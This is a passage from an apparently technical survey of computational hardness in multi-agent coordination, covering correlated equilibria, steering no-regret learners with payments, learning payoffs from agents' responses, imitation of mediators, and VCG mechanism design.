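Here $a_i$ is agent i's action in the profile, $a_{-i}$ is what the others do, and $p_i(x,y)$ is a nonnegative weight on the constraint that agent i shouldn't gain by playing y when told x. The weights lower a profile's value if agents would gain by leaving it, and raise its value if they would lose. When all weights are zero, the task is to find the profile with the highest welfare, which is already NP-hard in many succinct games. If a game's structure makes the search easy at all weights, the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find too. Jiang and Leyton-Brown prove this for games in which agents play two-agent games with their neighbours on a network without loops.

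Even if finding the optimum is NP-hard, that might not matter much if the mediator could get close to it. In the satisfiability game, the mediator can have the variable agents flip coins. A clause with three different variables is then unsatisfied only if the flips make all three of its literals false, so on average 7/8 of the clause agents earn 1.

### Even a slightly better equilibrium can be hard to find

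Barman and Ligett showed that close approximations like this are not available in general. They start from a succinct game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any profile has welfare of at least some target W. They then give every agent one extra action, b, and change the payoffs as follows:

| Agents choosing b | Payoff to each agent that chooses b | Payoff to each other agent |
|---|---|---|
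| None | – | w(a)/N |
| One | W/N | 0 |
| Two or more | c/N | 0 |

The number c is at least W/N and less than W. Take ten agents with W = 8 and c = 1. If nobody chooses b, the agents split the welfare of the original game equally. An agent that chooses b alone gets 0.8, and agents that choose b together get 0.1 each. The proof then has four steps:

1. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose b. Each agent gets 0.1, and would get nothing by switching.
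2. No coarse correlated equilibrium has lower welfare. An agent that always chooses b gets at least 0.1 whatever the others do, so it won't accept less, and total welfare is at least 1.
3. If the original game has a profile with welfare of 8 or more, the best such profile is an equilibrium of the new game. Each agent gets at least 0.8, so it gains nothing by choosing b. Nor can it gain by choosing another original action, because the agents split the welfare and no profile has more of it.
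4. Now suppose some coarse correlated equilibrium has welfare above 1. A profile in which anyone chooses b has welfare of at most 1, so the mediator must sometimes recommend original profiles. An agent that always chose b instead would get 0.8 whenever the mediator recommended an original profile, and would lose nothing the rest of the time. For this not to be worthwhile, each agent must average at least 0.8 across the original profiles. Their average welfare is then at least 8, so at least one of them reaches the target.

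An equilibrium better than the worst one therefore exists exactly when the original game has a profile that reaches W. A mediator that could find such an equilibrium, or prove that none exists, would solve the original NP-hard problem.

A profile that falls just short of the required welfare is not an equilibrium in the new game. If its welfare is 7.9, each agent gets 0.79 and would rather choose b for 0.8. The construction therefore rules out approximations like the coin flips. Large potential gains don't make the search easier either. The proof still works when c is 0.8, where the good equilibrium has at least ten times the welfare of the bad one.

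The same argument covers correlated equilibria and mediators designed to help the worst-off agent instead of maximising the total payoff. It also covers potential games, in which a single function rises or falls by exactly as much as the payoff of any agent that changes its action. In such games, agents that improve their payoffs one at a time always reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one.

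Barman and Ligett extended the theorem to approximate equilibria, but only at fine tolerances. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance, the most any agent can gain by deviating, is 1/(2N³), it is hard to find an equilibrium with welfare at least 1 + 1/N times that of the worst, in the sense that an efficient method would give efficient randomized algorithms for all of NP. For thirty agents, the tolerance is 1/54,000 and the welfare improvement is 3.3%. They also state that it is hard to more than double the worst welfare at a tolerance of 1/(2N²), or 1/1,800 for thirty agents. These results do not cover a fixed tolerance of 0.01 when there are eight or more agents. They also give an efficient method for games in which each agent responds only to a short summary of everyone's actions.

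Learning doesn't avoid this problem, because no-regret learners, including those that use V-learning, reach some equilibrium with no guarantee about its welfare. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) shows that learning a high-welfare equilibrium can be hard even with two agents and a fully known payoff table, where linear programming finds the best equilibrium efficiently. After T rounds, the learners' average play is a mixture of T pairs of independent strategies. Computing such a mixture with nearly the highest welfare is NP-hard unless T grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. This result applies when the required accuracy gets finer as the number of actions grows.

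### When agents choose whole plans

The efficient methods for finding some equilibrium assume that each agent has a short list of actions. In a game with many steps, an agent chooses a plan that covers every situation it might face. With two options in each of thirty situations, it has about a billion plans, even in a game with only two agents.

In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) proved that finding any correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when each agent picks a point from a region described by linear inequalities, even with a constant number of agents. The problem is PPAD-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time solution. The proof assumes that the answer is a list of polynomially many profiles and that the tolerance is small compared with the length of the list. One version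 of the theorem, for moderately small tolerances, depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has announced a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues keep this version conditional until human experts have verified that proof. The older algorithms still work whenever the actions fit in a short list.

Anagnostides and colleagues report an efficient method for finding correlated equilibria in Markov games of finite length with any fixed number of agents. But *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) proves that with many agents, a stricter kind of correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find, even if each agent has two actions and at most three neighbours. The paper uses this result to prove hardness for Markov games.

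*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding even one correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete when one agent's choice restricts what the others may do, as when agents draw on the same limited supply.

How hard it is to find the best equilibrium of a sequential game depends on when the mediator gives its recommendations. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether a game with many agents and chance events has an equilibrium above a given welfare. If the mediator gives each agent its whole plan at the start, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which puts it among problems believed to be harder than those in NP. In the game the paper constructs, any best equilibrium mixes exponentially many combinations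 of plans, so a mediator couldn't write it down as a short list. If the mediator instead reveals each recommendation when the agent needs it, the problem is NP-complete, and finding an equilibrium of any welfare takes only polynomial time. Step-by-step advice is therefore easier to compute, but the mediator has to stay in contact with every agent throughout the game.

Celli and colleagues studied coarse correlated equilibria in which agents receive advice at the start. They found a polynomial-time method for computing the best such equilibrium with two agents and no chance events, and proved that the problem is NP-hard with three or more agents.

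### What payoff queries cost

So far the mediator has had a full description of the game. If it can instead learn payoffs only by querying particular action profiles, a deterministic method for finding an exact correlated equilibrium must query at least 2^N/(N² + 1) profiles, even with two actions per agent. Babichenko and Barman proved this in *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium*.

The proof uses an opponent who chooses the payoffs as the algorithm queries them. Each action profile has a total, which is the sum of what each agent would lose by switching its own action. In a correlated equilibrium, the average of this total can't be negative. The opponent makes the total −1 at every profile the algorithm queries, so no mixture of those profiles is an equilibrium. An agent's loss from switching equals its gain from switching back, so the totals must sum to zero across all profiles.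 The opponent can offset all the negative totals with a positive total at a single profile the algorithm hasn't queried. If the algorithm's proposed equilibrium puts weight on unqueried profiles, the opponent chooses their payoffs so that this proposal fails too.

Randomization helps because the opponent can't anticipate the queries. In the method that Hart and Nisan describe, the algorithm simulates regret-based learners. In each round, every agent draws an action and asks what each of its own actions would have earned against the others' draws. For a tolerance of ε, the expected number of payoff queries is at most

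$$\frac{32\,NA\ln(2NA)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

At a tolerance of 0.1 and with two actions per agent, the numbers are:

| Agents | Payoffs in the full table | Profiles that an exact deterministic method must query | Payoff queries by the randomized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | at least 11 | about 236,000 |
| 30 | about 32 billion | at least 1.2 million | about 919,000 |
| 100 | about 10³² | at least 10²⁶ | about 3.8 million |

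For ten agents, reading the whole table takes less work than using the randomized method. The randomized method is more efficient only in larger groups, where the work it requires grows little faster than N.

Hart and Nisan's exponential lower bound for deterministic methods holds even if every payoff is 0 or 1 and the tolerance is 1/2. Exact randomized methods need exponential work if payoffs can be numbers with many digits, counting the length of the list of recommended profiles as part of the work. Hart and Nisan left open whether exact randomized methods also need exponential work when every payoff is 0 or 1.

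*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) further reduced the number of queries needed when agents have many actions. Earlier methods with low swap regret needed a number of queries that grew with N·A², while the paper's method needs about N·A multiplied by a power of log(NA). The exponent grows as 1/ε, so the method is attractive only when the tolerance ε is loose.

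None of these fast methods searches for high welfare. Consider a version of the all-ones game in which every agent earns 1 at one secret profile and nothing anywhere else. Almost every profile is an equilibrium with zero welfare. With thirty agents, a mediator that can only query payoffs must try about 537 million profiles on average to find the secret one. This example doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about NP.

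### What the agents would have to tell one another

If each agent knows only its own payoffs, the relevant measure of difficulty is the number of bits the agents must exchange. In *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, Hart and Mansour (2007) proved that reaching an exact Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many bits in N, while reaching some correlated equilibrium takes only polynomially many.

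To find the correlated equilibrium, every agent runs its own copy of the ellipsoid algorithm. Whenever the algorithm requires an expected payoff, the agent whose payoff it is computes it privately and broadcasts the result. Each message can summarise a billion payoffs, so this procedure takes far less communication than querying them one by one. But the bit count excludes the private computation, and without a shortcut, each agent may have to add up a billion terms for every number it sends.

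One of Hart and Mansour's constructions shows why finding a Nash equilibrium takes more communication. It divides the agents into two halves, each with a secret set of profiles. If the chosen profile is in a half's set, everyone in that half gets 2. If it isn't, two agents in that half play a game in which one wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to switch. A profile is therefore stable without randomization only if it is in both sets. Finding out whether the sets overlap takes 2^N bits of communication in the worst case.

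The same construction shows that finding the best correlated equilibrium can take just as much communication. If the two sets overlap, the mediator can recommend a profile that both halves like, for a welfare of 2N. Otherwise, no distribution achieves 2N. Agents that had found the best equilibrium could therefore determine whether the sets overlap by exchanging two more bits, one from each half. 2^N bits is about 134 megabytes for thirty agents and about 144 petabytes for sixty.

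### Hard families and particular games

These lower bounds apply to the hardest games in a family. They don't estimate how often such games occur, and the proofs construct their games to be hard. For example, Barman and Ligett's action b makes every near miss unstable, and many real games have no such action. The public goods game requires no search because its only correlated equilibrium is the one in which no one contributes.

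For games without an efficient method, Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest column generation. The mediator starts with a few profiles and solves the linear program for those alone, which also gives a weight (the dual value) for each incentive constraint. It then looks for the profile with the highest welfare after adjusting for these weights, adds it to the list if it would improve the solution, and solves the program again. The search for each new profile can still be NP-hard, but the mediator can use a standard integer programming solver for it. For any set of weights, the highest adjusted welfare is an upper limit on the welfare of every correlated equilibrium, so a mediator that stops early can calculate the most it could have gained by continuing.

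## Paying and steering agents that minimise regret

Even after a mediator has found an equilibrium with high welfare, agents that learn independently may settle on a worse one. In a stag hunt, each of N agents chooses stag or hare. Hare always earns 1/2. Stag earns 1 if all the others choose stag too, and nothing otherwise. Everyone choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing hare. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents using multiplicative weights in a game of this kind. The agents ended at the worse equilibrium from three of the four starting points shown.

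A principal could pay the agents to move to a better equilibrium. The principal usually can't inspect or choose the agents' learning algorithms, so Zhang, Farina and colleagues assume only that it knows a limit R(T) on each agent's regret over T rounds. Many common algorithms have such a limit, typically proportional to √T. Because this assumption is so weak, a guarantee must cover every algorithm with low regret, even those that seem designed to frustrate the principal.

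### Steering towards a known equilibrium

Suppose that the principal knows the game, that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that the target is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. The principal can add payments to the agents' payoffs but can't fine them. As T grows, the agents should play the target in nearly every round, and the average payment to each agent should shrink to zero. The following payments achieve both:

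| | All others play their part of the target | Someone else doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays its part | α | 1 + α |
| Agent plays anything else | 0 | 0 |

Here α is a small bonus. If all the others play their part of the target, the agent already has no reason to deviate, and the bonus breaks any tie. If someone else deviates, playing its part could lower the agent's payoff by up to 1, and the larger payment covers this. Playing its part is therefore always better by at least α. In the stag hunt with α = 0.1, an agent earns 1.1 by playing stag, whatever the others do, and 0.5 by playing hare.

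Each round in which an agent deviates from the target now adds at least α to its regret. Because its regret is limited, such rounds must become rare. The large payments must become rare too, since the principal owes them only when someone deviates. A larger α makes deviations rarer but raises the payment in every round. Zhang, Farina and colleagues balance these effects by setting α = √ε, where ε = 4N·R(T)/T. They prove that each agent's average payment and the distance of average play from the target are then each at most 2√ε.

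If R(T) = √T, this limit is $4\sqrt N/T^{1/4}$. For three agents, about 23 million rounds are enough to guarantee that they play the target at least 95% of the time and receive at most 0.1 each per round. For thirty agents, about 2.3 billion rounds are enough. The number of rounds grows as N², or as N⁶ if the principal wants to keep the group's total payment per round, on average, below a fixed amount. Both growth rates are polynomial, but the numbers of rounds are already large.

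### How much the principal must spend

The average payment can shrink to zero, but no fixed total budget is enough to guarantee success, even with two agents. The stag hunt illustrates the proof by Zhang, Farina and colleagues. Suppose the agents both choose hare whenever that is an equilibrium under the payments on offer. To break that equilibrium, the principal must offer more than 1/2 to an agent that chooses stag while the other chooses hare. The agents then play exactly that combination, collect the payment, and return to hare as soon as they can. A principal with a budget of 100 can therefore break the equilibrium fewer than 200 times. The agents' regret from these rounds stays bounded, so they still count as no-regret learners.

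Ordinary learners resist steering less. Once agents using multiplicative weights are close to the equilibrium in which everyone chooses stag, stag gives each of them a higher payoff, so they choose it more often even without payments. A limited budget could therefore be enough to steer them, but a principal that knows only R(T) can't rely on this.

The principal also can't phase out payments if the target isn't an equilibrium, and in a social dilemma full cooperation isn't one. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a correlated equilibrium with payments, in which agents have no reason to disobey the principal's recommendations once its payments are included. The paper proves that the equilibria that cost the principal nothing are exactly the ordinary correlated equilibria. So in the public goods game, nobody contributes unless the principal keeps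 paying at least 1 − r/N per contribution.

Whether paying agents is worthwhile can depend on N. Suppose the principal values a unit of welfare as much as a unit of its own money. If r = 1.8, each contribution raises welfare by 0.8. The principal must pay 0.4 per contribution with three agents but 0.94 with thirty, so it does best to pay nobody in the larger group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that, against some no-regret learners, no principal can do better in the long run than the best correlated equilibrium with payments, even if it knows the game exactly. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) reports a similar need for lasting payments in a setting where the principal also controls what agents learn about the state of the world.

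In games with several steps, the payment the principal must offer in a single round can grow with N. The principal may see only what agents did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct a version of the stag hunt in which one randomly picked agent usually chooses alone, earning 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag. With probability 1/(N + 1), the agents instead choose in turn, starting with a random agent and stopping at the first hare. If all choose stag, each earns 1.

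Suppose everyone currently chooses hare. Paying an agent for choosing stag when it is alone would get agents to switch, but the principal would have to keep paying after everyone had switched. It can avoid this only by paying an agent that was asked first, chose stag, and saw the next agent choose hare. This happens 1/N as often as an agent being asked alone, so the payment must exceed N/2. With twenty agents the payment must therefore exceed 10, so steering is impossible in such a game if payments are capped at 5 per agent per round.

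Steering works again if the cap can rise with T, but the average payment falls only as $T^{-1/8}$. In most of the small games that Zhang, Farina and colleagues simulated, a constant cap of 8 or less was enough.

### When the principal has no fixed target

If the target has agents randomize or correlate their actions, the principal must recommend actions as well as pay agents. It then uses the same payment rule to reward agents for following the recommendations. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that payments alone can fail to steer agents to a randomized equilibrium, even with two agents and two actions each.

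The principal must also have found the target equilibrium, which can be NP-hard in succinct games. Zhang, Farina and colleagues offer a method that computes the best equilibrium while steering agents towards it. The principal runs its own no-regret algorithm over recommendation schemes, with a penalty for any gain agents could make by disobeying. But the method's error bound includes the number of possible outcomes to the power 4/3, and a one-shot game has A^N outcomes. The bound shrinks as $T^{-1/6}$ over T rounds, so with two actions per agent, each additional agent multiplies the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given error by at least 256. When the target is known, the corresponding bound includes a factor of only √N. Zhang, Farina and colleagues didn't try to make these factors small, so the true growth may be slower.

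### Learning payoffs by paying

All of this assumes that the principal knows the agents' payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead study a principal who knows only the number of agents and their actions, and who learns the payoffs from how agents respond to payments.

Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it can mislead the principal if the agent is a no-regret learner, because the agent's behaviour depends on past payments. Suppose that contributing costs an agent 1/3, and the principal pays 1 per contribution for 90 rounds. Contributing is then ahead by a total of 60. If the principal lowers the payment to 1/4, keeping becomes better by 1/12 per round, but it takes 720 rounds to catch up. Until then the agent can go on contributing without regret, and the principal would wrongly conclude that 1/4 is enough.

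Zhang, Chen and colleagues solve this for a single agent by having the principal play a zero-sum game against it. The agent tries to maximise its payoff plus payment, and the principal tries to minimise that total:

1. The principal begins by offering 1 for every action. Payments must stay between 0 and 2 and always average 1 across actions.
2. The agent chooses its strategy, and the principal observes it.
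3. The principal lowers the payment for each action in proportion to how often the agent chose it, then adjusts all payments to restore the average.
4. After many rounds, the principal averages the payments it has offered. Actions with higher payoffs have lower average payments, and the differences between the averages estimate the differences between the payoffs.

In the example, the average payments approach 7/6 for contributing and 5/6 for keeping. The difference, 1/3, equals the cost of contributing, so the agent is indifferent between the two. In zero-sum games, the average play of two no-regret learners approaches equilibrium whatever algorithms they use, so the estimate of this cost still converges even though the agent remembers earlier payments.

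With more agents, the principal studies one agent at a time and keeps the others' actions fixed. It pays each of the others 2 for playing an assigned action, which outweighs any difference in their payoffs. It also privately sends a special signal to the agent under study and the name of the assigned action to each of the others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that agents have low regret separately for each signal. Without signals, an agent could build up a large negative regret while being paid to play its assigned action, and the principal would then learn nothing from its later choices for a long time. Whether payments alone could be enough is an open question.

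However many rounds the principal observes, it can't learn from an agent's behaviour how much that agent gains from what others do, because the agent's choices depend only on the differences between its own actions' payoffs. In the three-agent public goods game, agents behave exactly as they would if contributing lowered their own payoff by 1/3 and helped nobody. A principal that wants to maximise social welfare must therefore know from another source that contributions benefit others.

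### Why learning the whole game is intractable

The principal has to repeat the procedure for every agent and every combination of the others' actions. With thirty agents and two actions each, that means about 16 billion repetitions. The total number of rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{NA^3M^3+N^4A^4M^2C^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where M = A^N is the number of action profiles, ε is the accuracy of the estimated payoffs, and each agent's regret is at most C√T for every signal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe this as polynomial in the size of the game. But the size of the game is itself exponential in N, so in the sense used here, learning the game is intractable.

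In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) reduced the bound to order $MN^3C^2/\varepsilon^2$ by making the obvious search method work, in which the principal tests payments to narrow the range of possible values. Whenever the principal changes a payment, it gives the agents a new label, called a context, and they start learning afresh for that label. It tests two payments at a time, because an agent that is close to indifferent at one can't also be close to indifferent at the other. If the agent takes the paid action in at least three quarters of the rounds while the other agents stay in place, the payment was large enough, up to a small error; if it does so in at most one quarter, the payment was too small. Each pair of tests narrows the range by at least a tenth.

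The method uses on the order of N²M log(1/ε) private contexts, or more than a trillion for thirty agents with two actions. Each agent must treat every one of its own contexts as a new situation, forgetting what it learned in the others. The zero-sum method needs only A + 1 signals per agent.

No cleverer method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. To prove this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues count information:

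1. For each combination of the others' actions, an agent has A − 1 independent payoff differences. The whole game therefore has N(A − 1)A^(N−1) unknown numbers.
2. Suppose that agents don't randomize. In each round the principal sees one of A^N profiles, which gives it at most N log₂ A bits.
3. With two actions, there are N·2^(N−1) unknown numbers and N bits per round. Even if each unknown number could only be 0 or 1, the principal would need at least 2^(N−1) rounds.

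The table compares this minimum with the two upper bounds for agents with two actions, taking C = 1 and ε = 0.1 and leaving out constant factors in the upper bounds:

| Agents | Minimum rounds | Search with new contexts | Zero-sum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 22,000 | 9.5 million |
| 10 | 512 | 100 million | 25 trillion |
| 30 | 537 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10³¹ |

A second lower bound, C²/(4ε²), does not depend on the number of agents. An agent that is allowed some regret can behave as if its payoffs were slightly different, and the principal can't detect this until enough rounds have passed for the discrepancy to exceed the permitted regret.

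The total payment grows with the number of rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove this by adding one agent that earns 1 from an action that reduces everyone else's payoffs to zero. The principal learns nothing about the other agents in a round unless it pays this agent at least 1 to do something else. Learning such a 31-agent game can therefore cost the principal at least 537 million units, when no agent can earn more than 1 per round.

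The counting argument assumes that the payoffs are unrelated to each other. If the principal already knew that it faced a public goods game and only r was unknown, it could find r by studying a single agent.

### Steering without learning everything

Zhang, Chen and colleagues use their method as the first stage of a steering algorithm. The principal learns the game, computes the best correlated equilibrium with payments for its estimates, and pays slightly more than the estimates require in case they are wrong. The gap between the principal's average result and the best possible one shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ times a polynomial in M. Yorulmaz and Başar alternate between learning, computing and steering, and extend the approach to games with several steps where the principal sees only the outcome. The gap to the best equilibrium again shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and average payments shrink as $T^{-1/8}$.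 Both methods still scale exponentially with the number of agents because they learn the whole game.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ask whether a principal could steer agents without learning all the payoffs, and it seems that a principal with a target profile already in mind could. To apply the payment rule for a known target, the principal needs to know only that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the target is an equilibrium. It can check whether the target is an equilibrium by holding all but one agent there and searching for the smallest payment that keeps the remaining agent there too. Doing this for each of thirty agents takes 30 searches, compared with the roughly 32 billion that Yorulmaz and Başar's method needs for the whole game. If the target isn't an equilibrium, the same searches show how much the principal would have to keep paying. The exponential growth in searches therefore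 comes from looking for the best outcome among all profiles, and a principal can avoid it by accepting a reasonable target, such as "everyone contributes".

### Steering without payments

An agent inside the game may have no money to offer and can influence a learner only through its own actions. If it knows the learner's payoffs, it can usually earn about as much as it would by committing to its best fixed strategy and letting the learner respond.

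*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that this fails when the learner's payoffs are unknown. The proof uses two games that differ only in those payoffs. For any algorithm the steering agent uses, there is a no-regret learner against which the agent does well in one game but loses a constant amount per round in the other. This holds even if the agent knows it is in one of these two games. It can't find out which payoffs the learner has, whereas a principal that pays can make any action attractive enough to test. The failure occurs with only two agents, so group size doesn't cause it.

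Knowing more about how the learner updates its strategy can make steering possible again. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show this for a learner that has two actions and raises its payoff with every update, and for one that uses a known gradient method with known step sizes. In both cases the steering agent first estimates the learner's payoffs, then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for error. The share of rounds spent on estimation must shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

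### Copying a mediator that works

A mediator might avoid learning payoffs by imitating another mediator that already coordinates agents well. A navigation app, for instance, could learn from the routes that an earlier version recommended. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares the copy with the original in two ways. The value gap is how much worse off agents are under the copy than under the original if they always obey. The regret gap is how much more an agent could gain by disobeying the copy than by disobeying the original.

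Closing the value gap is fairly easy, because obedient agents can be treated as a single agent with many actions. But Tang and colleagues prove that even a perfect copy of the original mediator's recorded behaviour can leave a large regret gap. In their example, two agents share all rewards and follow a path on which they earn nothing. If the first agent leaves the path, the original mediator recommends actions from which neither agent alone can reach any reward, so disobeying gains nothing. No number of recordings of obedient agents will include this situation, so a copy may recommend something else there. The first agent can then earn a reward of 1 in nearly every remaining step, gaining H − 2 over an episode of H steps, or 28 over 30 steps.

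A mediator that sustains cooperation through threats is especially vulnerable to this problem. In the public goods game, the mediator threatens to contribute less reliably if an agent withdraws. If the threat works, nobody withdraws, and the recordings contain only full contribution. A copy of the mediator that kept contributing after a withdrawal would make free-riding worthwhile again. The recordings would need to include N more coalitions to show how the mediator responds to each agent withdrawing alone, unless the agents are interchangeable.

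One remedy is to require that the original mediator visit every state at least a share β of the time. Ordinary imitation then has a regret gap of at most order εuH/β, where ε is the copy's average error and u is the largest loss that one wrong step can cause. The shares add up to 1, so 1/β is at least the number of states, which can grow exponentially with N.

Tang and colleagues remove the factor 1/β with two algorithms. MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that a disobedient agent would reach often, but it still requires the original mediator to have visited every state. BLADES instead queries the original mediator for its recommendations in the states that disobedience leads to. In each training iteration, both algorithms go through every rule each agent might use to disobey. The number of rules grows only linearly with N but exponentially with the number of states. With two actions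 and ten states, each agent has about a million rules. Tang and colleagues leave practical approximations to future work.

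## Designing incentives for many agents with private preferences

A principal that only watches what agents do can't learn how much they benefit from one another's actions, so it may have to ask them. In a public goods game, an agent will understate its benefit if it must pay in proportion to what it reports, and exaggerate it if it pays nothing and wants others to contribute. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules under which agents do best by answering truthfully.

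Economists call an agent's private preferences its type. A mechanism takes a reported type from every agent and returns an outcome, sometimes with payments. It is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Conitzer and Sandholm (2014), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain why designers can consider only truthful mechanisms. If agents do best by lying to some mechanism, the designer can add a layer that takes their true types and submits the best lies for them. The outcome stays the same, and the agents have no reason to lie to the layer.

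### Paying agents to tell the truth

The main general method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It picks the outcome o* with the highest reported welfare and charges each agent for the loss that its presence causes the others:

$$\text{payment}_i=\max_o\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(o)-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(o^*)$$

Here $v_j(o)$ is the value that agent j reports for outcome o. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, use an example with three bidders for one item, which is worth $2 million to Alice, $1.7 million to Bob and $1 million to Carol. To set the payments, the VCG mechanism solves four problems:

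| Bidders considered | Best owner | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Alice | $2 million |
| All but Alice | Bob | $1.7 million |
| All but Bob | Alice | $2 million |
| All but Carol | Alice | $2 million |

Alice gets the item. Without her, the other two would have had a welfare of $1.7 million instead of nothing, so she pays $1.7 million. Bob and Carol pay nothing, because leaving either of them out changes nothing for the others.

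After the payment, an agent's payoff is the total welfare of the chosen outcome minus an amount it can't influence. The agent therefore does best when the mechanism finds the outcome with the highest welfare, and a truthful report helps the mechanism do that.

With N agents, the mechanism solves N + 1 problems, one for the whole group and one with each agent left out. With 30 bidders and a single item, it finds the highest bid 31 times, each time among at most 30 bids.

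### When the best outcome is too hard to find

The N + 1 problems become intractable when each one is NP-hard, as in combinatorial auctions, where bidders compete for several items and may value a bundle at more or less than the sum of its parts. Three bidders can divide ten items in 59,049 ways, and thirty bidders can do so in about 590 trillion. Finding the division with the highest welfare is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing substantially more than 1/√m of that welfare, where m is the number of items. For 100 items, 1/√m is one tenth.

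Nisan and Ronen show that bidders can lose the incentive to be truthful when the payment formula uses the results of a fast algorithm that finds a reasonably good outcome. Suppose the algorithm mistakenly gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who then pays the third-highest bid. If everyone is truthful, Bob wins and pays $1 million. But if Alice lowers her bid to $1.5 million, she becomes second, wins the item for $1 million and gains $1 million. Bob would then bid below Alice, and so on. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and sometimes even Carol wins.

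VCG payments give each agent a stake in total welfare, so an agent that spots a better outcome than the algorithm found has a reason to lie about its preferences to bring that outcome about. Alice's lie, for example, raises welfare from $1.7 million to $2 million.

Truthfulness survives if the algorithm fixes a limited set of outcomes in advance and always finds the best one in that set. It could, for example, always sell all the items together to whoever values them most. This is fast and truthful, but with thirty bidders and 100 items it guarantees only a thirtieth of the highest welfare. Nisan and Ronen prove that truthful mechanisms with VCG payments essentially have to work this way. They also prove that any such mechanism that isn't fully optimal sometimes withholds an item from the only agent that wants it:

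1. If the mechanism isn't optimal, its set leaves out some division of the items.
2. Suppose each agent values exactly the bundle it would get in that division at 1, and anything without that bundle at 0. No two agents then want the same item.
3. The missing division is the only one that satisfies everyone. The mechanism can't choose it, so at least one agent fails to get an item that nobody else wants.

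The result for cost minimisation is harsher. Suppose a truthful mechanism must send a film to several places over links whose owners know their own costs. If it ever picks a set of links that isn't the cheapest, its total cost can be arbitrarily far above the lowest possible cost. This is because raising the costs of all links outside the cheapest set leaves the lowest possible cost unchanged, but truthfulness forces the mechanism to keep choosing a more expensive set.

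These proofs cover VCG payments and a weighted version. Other truthful payment rules might avoid the problem, but few are known. Nisan and Ronen propose a compromise in which each agent reports its type and may also suggest a different input for the algorithm. For example, Alice could truthfully report $2 million and suggest running the algorithm as if she had bid $1.5 million. The mechanism runs the algorithm on every suggested input and keeps the outcome with the highest reported welfare. An agent then has no reason to lie unless it knows of a lie that works better than any suggestion it could make.

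### How much agents must communicate

Gemp and colleagues say that central coordination becomes intractable partly because the coordinator must ask more agents for their preferences. Each additional agent adds only one more answer to collect, but that answer can be exponentially long. In a combinatorial auction of $m$ items, a bidder may have a separate value for each of the $2^m-1$ possible bundles, which is more than a billion numbers for thirty items.

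Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, prove that in the worst case, however the questions are chosen, finding the best division of items between two agents can take as much communication as having one agent report all its values. A division is best if, for every other bundle the first agent could have had, its gain from switching would not exceed the second agent's loss. A list of bundle prices can show this, because each price difference can lie between the gain and the loss. Any procedure that finds the best division must also reveal such prices, and for some preferences only one list works, so the procedure must reveal that exact list, with a price for every bundle.

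This holds even with two honest agents, so neither group size nor lying causes it. Accepting a worse outcome doesn't help much. With two bidders, selling all the items as one bundle to the higher bidder secures at least half of the highest possible welfare, but guaranteeing more than half takes exponential communication.

The best division is much easier to find for some kinds of preferences. If items are substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never makes an agent want less of another, one price per item is enough and agents can find the best division with polynomial communication. If all items are identical, agents can get as close as they like to the best division using a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the number of items.

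Requiring a mechanism to be truthful can lower the welfare it can guarantee. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes auctions in which each extra item is worth less to a bidder the more items the bidder already has. With m items, a truthful mechanism that queries the values of only polynomially many bundles can't guarantee more than about 1/√m of the highest possible welfare. Without the truthfulness requirement, a constant fraction is possible.

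*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) shows that the communication a mechanism needs also depends on the definition of truthfulness. In an auction with several rounds of messages, the weaker definition requires honesty to be best only if the other bidders follow strategies that make sense for some preferences. The stronger definition requires honesty to be best even if another bidder reacts perversely to earlier messages. When the items are substitutes, VCG achieves the highest welfare under the weaker definition with polynomial communication. Under the stronger definition, Qiu proves that no deterministic mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee any constant share of that welfare as the number of items grows. The proof requires many bidders, and randomised mechanisms can do much better. The stronger definition seems more relevant to agents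 that are still learning, since they may not yet follow any sensible strategy.

### Computing a rule for a particular group

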